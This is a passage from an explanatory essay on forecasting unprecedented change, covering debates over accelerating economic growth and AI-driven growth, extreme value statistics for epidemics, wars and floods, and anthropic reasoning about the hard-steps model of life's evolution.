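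He also doubts Kremer's explanation. Much of the growth in farming societies may have come from clearing land and from crops spreading to new places, rather than from new inventions. When Garfinkel used more recent data to estimate one of the main quantities in Kremer's model, the model no longer clearly predicted hyperbolic growth.

Garfinkel estimated *B* using only the population figures from before 1700, to see what they could show even if they were right. He got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. Exponential growth, with a *B* of 0, falls well inside that range, and so do values that would lead to infinity. The case for acceleration over the whole period therefore relies heavily on what happened after 1700.

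Christiano, whose argument against a sharp break appears in the discussion of industry, accepts that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very unreliable. He calculates that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it by about 13,000 over the previous ten thousand years. Nobody thinks it grew nearly that much, so growth must have sped up at some point between the two revolutions. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, perhaps because the usual figure for AD 1 is too low, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is far more plausible, and the evidence for acceleration before 1500 largely disappears.

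Christiano's main objection is that Garfinkel's alternative gets too much credit. A history of three separate exponential eras has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Yet Christiano argues that it fits very badly for the period since 1500, the only one with reasonably good data, because growth rose gradually over those centuries instead of switching from one rate to another. He adds that real populations fluctuate a lot, so a few deviations are no evidence against a curve that allows for noise.

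Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries would also look gradual, and that even the figures for 1500 to 1800 are educated guesses for most of the world. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also reached Europe, Asia and Africa in those centuries and raised the number of people the land could feed. This one-time gain makes the underlying trend harder to see.

The two men also disagree about newer archaeological evidence. Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, on the assumption that more people leave more remains. Several studies using this method show a region's population growing in a burst around the time intensive farming began there, which fits Garfinkel's view. Christiano objects that people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so remains can increase sharply even if the population doesn't. Garfinkel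 himself thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that these counts are useless for settling the question.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, which was Kremer's result, but that the important question is whether *B* is above 0. Evidence against 1 is not evidence against 0.55, and both values produce a curve that goes to infinity. He also pointed out that judging which of two curves fits better requires stating how large the errors should be and whether one error makes the next more likely, because any curve fits if every gap between it and the data counts as noise. He partly conceded the main point, agreeing that growth may well have sped up in episodes, all of which could be in the past.

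This dispute has a limited effect on forecasts, because episodes of faster growth can recur, as they do in Hanson's model, and a smooth curve can flatten out. Christiano says that history leaves him at "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will take off soon, and that changing his mind about Garfinkel's evidence would not shift his view much. Both positions count against being sure that growth will stay near its present rate. Garfinkel's reading does remove one argument for acceleration, which is that growth has always risen with the size of the economy and should be expected to keep rising unless there is a reason for it to slow. If the industrial revolution was instead a single event, forecasters need a specific reason to expect another.

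### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In Kremer's explanation, new ideas raise output, higher output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas, so growth gets faster each time the cycle repeats.

In the twentieth century, the link from output to population broke down as people in richer countries had fewer children instead of more. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. One explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

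In Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. If the population stops rising, technology grows at a constant rate and the acceleration ends. If new ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, growth slows down.

World output doubled about three times between 1960 and 2019. With a *B* of 0.55, that should have tripled the growth rate, but growth fell from around 5% a year in the 1960s to less than 4% after 2000. So the acceleration did stop, about two generations ago, and for a reason economists can identify. The best argument against simply extending the old curve is that one of its causes no longer operates.

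### Could machines close it again?

Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and other workers, higher output can pay for more computers to run more AI systems, which produce more ideas. The number of minds would again grow with the economy, as it did when most people lived by farming. As Hanson pointed out, machines also multiply faster than people, so each turn of the loop would take less time.

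The mathematics supports this if the starting assumption holds. Roodman examined economies in which people reinvest part of their output in every input, including labour and technology. Such an economy almost never grows at a steady rate. It either dies out or keeps accelerating. The standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that one input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

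In Roodman's illustrative economy, growth remains unstable even as research gets harder, unless each doubling of technology makes research spending more than 500 times less productive. American data since 1930 suggest a factor of about eight. The difficulty of finding ideas slows this kind of growth but doesn't stop it, as long as the number of researchers can grow with output. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether machines can replace people in nearly all the work that growth requires.

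### Two centuries of steady growth

Income per person in the richest countries has grown at close to 2% a year for a very long time. In the United States, it has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, a 29-fold increase in two hundred years. Machines took over much of the ploughing, weaving, carrying and calculating during that period, but growth did not speed up for long. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of income per person.

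Roodman replies that nobody has a simple theory of why this growth has been so steady, so it might be a temporary departure from a longer trend. That is possible, but the last two centuries, though a short part of history, provide most of the evidence on how income grows once it is already rising quickly. In the estimates he uses, world income per person rose from $400 a year in 10,000 BC to just $566 in 1500. American income has since doubled almost five times.

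The economist Charles Jones suggests that so much automation may have changed so little because the tasks that stay slow become bottlenecks. This resembles Hanson's point that improving one part of an economy usually does little for the whole. Suppose making a product involves ten tasks that each take a worker an hour. However much machines speed up nine of them, the worker can make at most ten times as much as before, because the tenth still takes an hour.

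The growth rate during this transition depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks. If automating the nine tasks takes 50 years, the tenfold gain amounts to 4.7% a year, which is fast but well short of explosive. If it takes ten years, growth averages 26% a year and then stops. On this argument, growth stays within limits until machines can also do the last essential tasks, which may be the hardest to automate. Explosive growth could still follow, so slow growth during partial automation would be poor evidence about what happens when automation is complete.

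### Growth by equal amounts

Recent progress may have been slower than even steady exponential growth. Callum Jones and colleagues found that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, which corresponds to *B* = −1 in the formula at the start of this section.

They set American productivity in 1947 at 1 and found that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, about 1.25% after 40 years, and about 1% after 60. To test whether growth is additive, they fitted an exponential and an additive model to the years 1947 to 1983 and forecast the years up to 2019. Productivity fell well below the exponential forecast and stayed close to the additive one. If growth is additive, the slowdown that has long puzzled economists needs no explanation, because each year has added about as much as the one before.

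The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries in the study. The exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. The study found no lasting acceleration even in Asian economies famous for "miracle growth", such as Taiwan.

This is strong evidence against the idea that productivity is still accelerating unnoticed. The yearly gains stayed flat even though far more people were doing research, so a large increase in AI researchers might also achieve less than the loop suggests. But the finding describes a period in which people did nearly all the research. Total output can also accelerate while productivity rises in equal steps, if machines add enough to the supply of labour.

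The yearly gain in productivity also rose around 1930. With productivity in 1890 set at 1, Jones and colleagues estimate that the gain was about 0.02 a year before 1930 and about 0.07 by 1950. Neither of their models could have predicted this. A forecaster in 1925 who had correctly chosen the additive model would still have failed to predict that the yearly gain would more than triple over the next 25 years.

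## Can the chance of a record-breaking event be estimated from smaller ones?

Extremal events, such as record floods, come from the same process as smaller ones, so statisticians can estimate the chance of one larger than any yet seen. The jump in yearly productivity gains around 1930 was harder to forecast because it came from a change in how growth worked, and there was no sign of it in earlier figures.

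### The record rule

Suppose a town has noted its river's highest level each year for 100 years. If the order of the years carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability, the highest level across those years and next year is equally likely to fall in any of the 101. The chance that next year sets a record is therefore 1/101, or about 1%. In general, after *n* observations, the next one is a record with probability 1/(*n* + 1), assuming no ties. *Extremes and Records* (2019) gives the same result for independent draws from a single distribution.

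The rule also works for longer periods. The highest flood of 110 years has a 10 in 110 chance of falling in the last ten, so the town has a 9% chance of a new record within a decade. Within a century the chance is 50%, so if the town builds its flood wall exactly as high as the worst flood so far, the river has an even chance of topping it in that time.

Records become rarer as the list of observations grows. The expected number in the first century is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, but in the second century it is 0.7. A record can therefore stand for a very long time. Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*, give the example of Oxford, where rainfall measurements go back to 1767. The wettest month is still September 1774, about 15% wetter than any other, so measurements begun in 1800 would include no month like it.

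The record rule requires no knowledge of how floods vary in size, but it does not predict how far the next record will exceed the last. The town needs to know whether to expect an extra ten centimetres or three metres.

### Reading the chance off the tail

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of an event of a given size from the largest events on record. Engineers in the Netherlands have used it to decide how high to build dykes. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies it to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people.

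They first chose a death-toll threshold, because small epidemics may follow a different pattern from large ones. A higher threshold excludes more small epidemics but leaves less data. They settled on 200,000 deaths, which 25 of the epidemics exceeded.

Next they fitted a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the sizes above the threshold. Mathematicians have proved that this curve approximates the upper tail of a very wide range of distributions, provided the threshold is high enough. Its formula is

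share of large epidemics that kill more than *x* = (1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *u* is the threshold, *β* sets the scale and *ξ* determines how slowly the chance falls as *x* grows. Far above the threshold, the chance falls roughly as *x* to the power −1/*ξ*, and 1/*ξ* is called the tail exponent. Cirillo and Taleb estimated *β* at 1.17 million and *ξ* at 1.62.

The formula can then be applied to a size that no epidemic has reached. It gives an epidemic above the threshold a 1.8% chance of killing at least 500 million people. The data contain about one epidemic above the threshold per century, so the chance of one that deadly would be about 1.8% per century. The true rate of epidemics above the threshold is probably higher, since many ancient ones must be missing from the list.

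The estimate of *ξ* has a standard error of 0.52. The table shows the share of large epidemics that exceed each size if *ξ* is one standard error lower or higher and *β* stays the same.

| Deaths | *ξ* = 1.10 | *ξ* = 1.62 | *ξ* = 2.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60% | 63% | 66% |
| 10 million | 12% | 19% | 25% |
| 100 million | 1.6% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| 500 million | 0.4% | 1.8% | 4.1% |

The three curves almost agree at 1 million deaths, where data are plentiful, but differ by a factor of eleven at 500 million. All three fit the historical record fairly well, so more careful fitting would not remove much of this uncertainty.

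When *ξ* is above 1, the formula implies an infinite average death toll. No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb adjusted the curve to stop at the world population. The adjusted average was 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million in the raw data. The raw average is too low because the sample is unlikely to include the very rare epidemics that would raise it most.

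The shape of the tail is also in dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics just as well and has a finite average. Corral also found that the tail exponent kept rising as he raised the threshold, which should not happen if the exponent is fixed. But this dispute makes little difference to the forecast, and far less than the uncertainty about *ξ*. Corral's curve implies that 0.45% of epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths would kill over 500 million people, and the curve of Cirillo and Taleb implies 0.61%.

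### Wars between states

In the mid-twentieth century, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars break out at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution with a fixed exponent. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a test of this idea that Clauset first published in 2018. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, from the Correlates of War database.

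The data were consistent with both of Richardson's claims, although the power law held only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Among these, wars become only about 3.4 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Clauset estimated a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which caused 16.6 million battle deaths.

He then asked whether the relative peace since 1945 shows that war has changed. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated many histories to see how often luck alone would produce such a lull, keeping the real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the 95 real ones. In 62% of these histories, at least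 one period was as long and as peaceful.

That 62% is the chance of a lull somewhere in the 181 years. It is the right figure if people picked out the years after 1940 only because they turned out to be peaceful. But someone who already had a reason to expect peace at that time, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, needs the chance that those particular years would be so quiet. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, there would be about a 10% chance of five or fewer falling in the last 64, so the quiet is weak evidence of a change.

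Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to count as a statistically significant change. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. In an interview with Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that 70 to 75 more years without a war on the scale of the world wars would be enough. A real change could therefore go undetected for generations, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

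We can estimate the chance of large wars from small ones only if wars escalate in the same way at every size. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, tested this with yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008. From one year to the next, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise in deaths was about as common as an equally large fall. Simulated wars that followed this pattern reached realistic sizes, but without escalation they stayed too small. The largest civil wars, however, tended to die down, so extrapolating from small civil wars would predict too many enormous ones.

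### Can two thousand years of wars be pooled?

Ninety-five wars is a very small sample for this purpose, and one remedy is to include earlier conflicts. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths, including civilians, and estimated *ξ* at about 1.5. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If they start at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is 52%, so a gap of that length is no sign that the rate has changed.

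The answer depends on whether death tolls are adjusted for population. Scaling each conflict's deaths to today's world population reduced the average gap to 35 years and the chance of 60 quiet years to 18%. Scaling makes sense for measuring the risk to an average person. But as a model of how wars grow, it implies, in Clauset's example, that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

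Many of the death tolls are also little better than guesses. Historians often put the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million deaths, partly because the tax census shrank afterwards, but it may have shrunk because fewer officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb accept that the true toll could be ten times smaller. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears in Correlates of War with about 111,000 battle deaths, while the usual estimate of all deaths is 20 million (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*). Historians also group campaigns that lasted for generations, such as the Mongol conquests, into a single event, which makes early wars look larger.

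Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by resampling the conflicts and by removing some at random, and *ξ* almost always stayed above 1. This is good evidence that random errors matter little, but the checks don't address errors that run in one direction, such as those that would arise if chroniclers usually exaggerated. They also don't assume that all these conflicts had a common cause. A curve that fits Roman revolts and world wars together may describe the mixture well without being right for the wars of this century.

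### Simulated winters

Climate scientists can add to a short record by simulating the weather. In January 2014, south-east England had 30% more rain than in any January for more than a century. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, asked whether anyone could have predicted this. Their method is called UNSEEN, for "unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles".

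Researchers ran a climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions to simulate 22,400 winter months that could have happened between 1980 and 2015, compared with the 210 that were observed. They checked that the average, spread and shape of the simulated rainfall matched the observations, then counted how often a simulated month was wetter than the observed record. In south-east England, the chance of at least one record month in any given winter was 7%, which makes a new record more likely than not within a decade. Across four regions of England, the chance of a record in at least one region was 34% each winter.

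The simulations also show that extreme value theory can give very poor estimates from a short record. When Thompson and colleagues fitted a tail to samples of 35 years, the upper end of the range was a 1% chance per winter of a month with at least 234 mm of rain. In the full set of simulations, the chance was 0.05%, twenty times lower.

UNSEEN relies on the model's physics instead of a statistical assumption about the tail, so its estimates are only as good as the model. The checks use just 35 years of observations, which cannot directly confirm that the model's most extreme months are realistic. *Potential for surprising heat and drought events in wheat-producing regions* describes later checks of whether the simulations drift over time and whether they are independent of one another, since near-copies of the same season would add no information.

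Thompson and colleagues assumed that the climate was stable over the period, but later work adjusts for warming. *Recent European marine heatwaves are unprecedented but not unexpected* shifted 2,520 simulated summers to match the sea temperatures of 2024 before counting the extremes.

### When the process itself changes

These studies show that an unprecedented event can have a sizeable probability. But each estimate assumes that the future will follow the same process as the past, or that researchers know how the process is changing.

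The chance of extreme heat in Britain has changed for a known reason. According to *The increasing likelihood of temperatures above 30 to 40 °C*, somewhere in the United Kingdom would reach 40°C only once in hundreds or thousands of years without human influence on the climate, but the chance is now rising fast. The country first passed 40°C in July 2022, beating the old record by 1.6°C. An estimate based only on past temperatures would have been too low. Climate models could do better because they can include the known effects of greenhouse gases. Nobody has a comparable model of how a foraging society becomes a farming one, or of what might follow industrial society.

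Economic growth badly violates the assumption of a stable process. By the usual estimates, the world economy grew faster in the eighteenth century than in any earlier one, faster again in the nineteenth, and fastest of all in the twentieth. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) explains that, under the record rule, whether one observation sets a record is independent of whether earlier ones did. If every ordering of the last 100 centuries' growth rates were equally likely, the chance that each of the last three set a record would be 1/98 × 1/99 × 1/100, or about one in a million. The order is clearly not random, so the record rule cannot give the chance that growth will be faster still in the next century.

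Extreme value theory has the same limitation, since even perfect records of foraging populations could not have shown how likely farming was to begin. Forecasters have to estimate the chance of a transition by counting past transitions, and they have only a handful.

### Heavy tail or new process?

Sometimes it is unclear whether the process has changed. Suppose the town's river floods far above its old record. Either this was a rare flood on the same river, or something has changed upstream, such as a forest being cut down. Before the flood, engineers put the chance of such a change at 2%, and they think a changed river would flood this high one year in four.

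If the unchanged river would flood this high one year in 200, the chance that something has changed rises from 2% to about 50%. If it would do so only one year in 10,000, the chance rises to 98%. The engineers therefore need to know how often the unchanged river would flood to a height it had never reached before, which is where their data are weakest. A second flood of the same height the following year would raise the 50% to 98%. Large wars happen too rarely to settle such questions quickly.

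Several researchers have searched the war data for a date when the pattern changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all the wars rather than just the largest, and found 1950 the most likely date. An earlier analysis by Hjort had pointed to 1965. Fagan and colleagues found changes around 1910 and 1950, before and after the world wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994. But when they tested the available methods on artificial data with 600 events and one known change, most found the wrong number of changes. *Pi-Change* (2026) reports two main changes in the record, but its method treats major wars as likely times for a change, so it is not an independent check on the dates.

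The choice of database matters too. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object that for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Correlates of War counts a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. This leaves out many colonial wars and makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. Using a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars became much less frequent after 1950. This is the best statistical evidence for a real change, though it excludes guerrilla wars and other unconventional conflicts.

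The two sides' forecasts differ less than their dispute suggests. Clauset puts the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% a century. That chance falls to about 28% if large wars keep starting at the rate of 1940 to 2003 and are as likely as before to become enormous. Giving the two views equal weight produces an estimate of about 36%.

Evidence about the causes of war can add information that the death counts lack. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, notes that wars now rarely end in the conquest of territory, conscription has shrunk, and rich countries no longer plan for war with one another. He adds that war may have become less likely even as the worst possible war has become more destructive. The record from 1823 to 2003 includes no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a tail fitted to it may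 badly underestimate how many people such a war would kill.

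## What can the history of life tell observers whose existence depended on it?

Observers can only look back on histories that produced observers. The resulting bias, called an observer selection effect, affects every transition on which our existence depended. For example, no one lives on a planet where life never began to record that it didn't, whereas people can record quiet decades as well as violent ones.

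### What our existence shows

Observers who investigate their own planet's past will find that life started there, whether life starts on half of all Earth-like planets or on one in a trillion. Observers would be far rarer in the second case, but every one of them would still find this. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) notes that if only one planet had intelligent life, "we would find ourselves on it". The fact that life started on our planet therefore cannot help us tell whether life is common or rare.

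Our existence does count against the possibility that observers are extremely unlikely to arise on any given suitable planet. If each of *N* suitable planets has a chance *p* of producing observers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) illustrates this with a million planets. If *p* is one in 100 million, there is only a 1% chance that any observers exist. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is 63%, and if *p* is one in 100,000 or higher, it is practically 100%. So our existence suggests that *p* is not far below one in a million, but gives almost no evidence about how far above that it might be. In a universe with more planets, *p* could be lower still.

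Some philosophers draw a much stronger conclusion. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they imply, because more observers means more chances for any given person to exist. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, compare two possible universes, one with 10 civilisations and one with 10 billion. This rule makes the second universe a billion times more likely before anyone considers astronomical evidence. Both teams set the rule aside because of such results, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that it would overturn their own conclusions.

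### Carter's argument from our late arrival

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our appearance is more informative than the fact that we appeared. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. It is surprising that these two times are so close, because the pace of evolution and the life of a star depend on quite different processes.

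Carter asked how long evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers. If it needed far less time than the Sun allows, observers should have appeared while Earth was young. If it needed about the same time, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter concluded that it typically needs far longer than the Sun allows. In that case, almost no planets produce observers in time, and those that do usually produce them late, as Earth did.

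He attributed the delay to a small number of hard steps, transitions so unlikely that the expected wait for each is longer than the time available. Evolution also needed many easier steps, but these happened quickly enough to add little to the delay.

### Why hard steps spread out evenly

If a single hard step has an expected wait of 100 billion years and a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion, the chance that the step happens in time is about 5%. Since this chance is spread almost evenly over the habitable period, a step that does happen comes, on average, about halfway through it. If the expected wait were 10 trillion years, the step would happen on only about 0.05% of such planets, but on those planets it would still come about halfway through on average.

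For *n* hard steps that must happen in order, the chance that all of them happen within a time *T* is approximately

*T*^*n* / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the expected waits. On the planets that succeed, the dates of the steps are like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. They divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, counting the time left at the end, and every gap has the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1). Hanson developed this result in the 1990s. As Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, explain, it holds however difficult each step is. Difficulty determines how many planets succeed, but not when the steps happen on those that do.

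Suppose there were five hard steps in 5.5 billion years. That period covers Earth's first 4.5 billion years and the roughly one billion left before the brightening Sun makes complex life impossible. Five steps divide it into six gaps, which average 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years. The table compares the resulting dates with evidence for the five steps that Mills and colleagues found were proposed most often.

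| Step | Average date in the model (billion years ago) | Evidence on Earth (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.6 | By 3.7, perhaps by 4.2 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 | By about 2.4 |
| Complex cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | Between 1.9 and 1.6 |
| Animals | 0.8 | Before 0.54 |
| Humans | 0.1 in the future | 0.0002 |

If each step had an expected wait of 100 billion years, only about 4 planets in a billion would complete all five. If each expected wait were ten times longer, success would be 100,000 times rarer, but the average dates of the steps on successful planets would stay the same.

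The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because random points on a line usually bunch together more than these dates do. Mills and colleagues put the shortest gap between the steps at 500 to 600 million years. Five random dates would have about a 10% chance of all four gaps exceeding 500 million years. Some researchers have also used even spacing to test which events count as hard steps, so some of the regularity may come from the way people chose the events, as with the milestone lists discussed earlier.

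The number of hard steps is also uncertain. Carter first proposed one or two, when scientists thought life on Earth had another 5 billion years. After they cut this to about a billion, he raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Hanson and colleagues estimate about four steps if the 1.1 billion years they think remain are typical of the gaps between steps, but twelve or thirteen if the 0.4 billion years before the first life are typical.

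Since 1953, researchers have used the same mathematical model for cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in a single cell. They have confirmed that risk rises with age as the model predicts. But cancer researchers can observe millions of patients, including those who never develop the disease, whereas we know the history of only one inhabited planet.

### Does an early start mean that life starts easily?

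Life appeared soon after Earth became habitable, and many scientists have inferred from this that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how strongly the early start supports that inference. They assumed that life had the same chance of starting each year, and that observers could exist by now only if life had started early enough for them to evolve.

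In the optimistic case, life had 3 billion years in which to start and did so within the first 0.2 billion. If life starts easily, such an early start is almost certain. If life hardly ever starts, its starting date on a planet with observers is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 3 billion years, so the chance of a start this early is 0.2/3, or one in 15. The early date therefore raises the odds that life starts easily by a factor of about 15. In the most cautious cases, life took 0.8 of the available 0.9 billion years to start, and the date raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1.

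People's conclusions should then depend heavily on their prior, the probability they gave to life arising easily before they considered the date. Someone who began with even odds should move to about 94% in the optimistic case. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against should move to only about 1.5%. Spiegel and Turner found that Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had earlier reached a confident conclusion mainly because they treated low rates as improbable from the start.

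Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to avoid this problem by reporting only how much the evidence should shift the odds, whatever odds someone starts with. He also treated how long intelligence takes to evolve as unknown. If life appeared within a time *t* and Earth stays habitable for a time *T*, this early start multiplies the odds that life begins easily by at least *T*/(2*t*), provided *t* is fairly short. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, applied the method to newer evidence.

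| Evidence of early life | Age (billion years) | Minimum odds for easy life |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.47 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil microbial mounds in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in ancient crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Only the last passes 10 to 1, which statisticians conventionally call strong evidence. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues estimated the date in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (2024), using genetic differences between living species as a clock. They chose genes that had duplicated before this ancestor lived, so each later split between species appears twice in the family tree, once for each copy. Both appearances must have the same date, so they could use each fossil date twice. They estimated that the ancestor lived between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years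 ago and had about 2,600 proteins, comparable to a modern bacterium. Life must have begun earlier to produce something so complex.

The 13 to 1 figure is uncertain because it depends on the date used for early life and on the number of hard steps assumed to follow. Moody and colleagues give a wider range of 4.52 to 3.94 billion years when they combine their analyses, and at the younger end Kipping's formula gives less than 6 to 1. Kipping also treats everything between the first life and human intelligence as a single step. If that stretch contained four hard steps, life would have had to start earlier to leave time for them, so an early start would be less surprising even if life rarely begins. With four steps, the same calculation gives between 5 and 6 to 1 for the date of 4.2 billion years.

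Brewer and colleagues showed that the rival formulas are compatible, because they concern slightly different questions about what the date life began adds to other knowledge. The researchers still concluded that an early start does not rule out life being very rare.

### Were the later transitions just as unlikely?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended Spiegel and Turner's method to a series of transitions, which in one version were the origins of life, complex cells and human intelligence. They let the expected wait for each fall anywhere between the time a bacterium takes to divide and ten billion billion years, and gave every tenfold range within these limits the same prior probability.

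Without any dates from Earth's history, the probability that a planet like Earth had more than a 1% chance of completing all three transitions was 27%. Including the dates lowered it to 0.2%. Complex cells appeared about 2 billion years after the first life, which makes a very short expected wait implausible. But the dates are not evidence against very long expected waits, because observers would see much the same dates however long the expected wait was. Most of the probability therefore moves to rates so slow that almost no planet completes all three transitions.

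The result depends on how long a wait Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed. A researcher would have to rule out in advance any expected wait above about 40 billion years to put even 10% probability on rates that give intelligent life at least a one in ten chance. They call such a limit unrealistically small, since a transition might need many rare chemical or genetic accidents to coincide. That is a reasonable argument for considering very long waits, but it does not show how much probability they deserve, and the fossil record cannot show this either.

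### Did each transition wait for the right conditions?

Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why we would then have appeared so late. Mills and colleagues think that changes in Earth's environment explain the delay. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen has stayed close to its present level only since about 400 million years ago. They estimate that people need at least 53% of the present level to live anywhere permanently, and that open fires need about 88%. By these estimates, Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less of it.

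They also question whether a transition that seems to have happened only once must have been unlikely. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a trace. For example, plants and algae descend from an ancient cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same only 90 to 140 million years ago, and it has just three known species. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know. The first lineage to succeed may also stop others from following, by filling the habitat or destroying the conditions that made the transition possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, removed the chemical environment in which life began.

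Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-step model. Oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was a hard step, the delay still came from waiting for an unlikely event. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version in which intelligence could evolve only after animals colonised land, which they could not do until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago. Faster rates became more plausible, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance. The changing environment therefore weakens Carter's argument that our late arrival shows we were lucky, but we may still have been lucky.

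### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

A second, independent origin of life would be the most informative discovery. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that life starts on half of all suitable planets or on one in a billion. If scientists found life on Mars that had arisen separately from life on Earth, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis would rise by a factor of 500 million. An early date for life on Earth raises them by a factor of 15 at most in Spiegel and Turner's realistic cases. Life on Mars would be much stronger evidence because our existence did not depend on it, as it did on life starting on Earth.

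Astronomers may be able to test the later steps by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. If life itself is a hard step, gases made by living things should be rare. If life is easy but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should have gases made by simple microbes but little oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on older Earth-like planets.

Small, dim stars called red dwarfs offer another test of the hard-step model. A typical one lasts about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth will be habitable. Since the chance of completing *n* hard steps rises with *T*^*n*, an equally suitable planet around a red dwarf would be about 40,000 times as likely to complete two of them. Most observers should then live around red dwarfs, but we do not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that these planets are unsuitable for complex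 life. Finding that they are suitable would count against the model.

On Earth, researchers can compare when each transition became possible with when it happened. A short delay would suggest that environmental conditions had been holding evolution back, while a long one would need another explanation. Too little oxygen can explain why there were no humans during the first 4.2 billion years, but not why there were none for most of the last 400 million. If laboratory work found an easy chemical route to life, that would be strong evidence against the claim that life's origin was a fluke.

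### Which past transitions can forecasters count?

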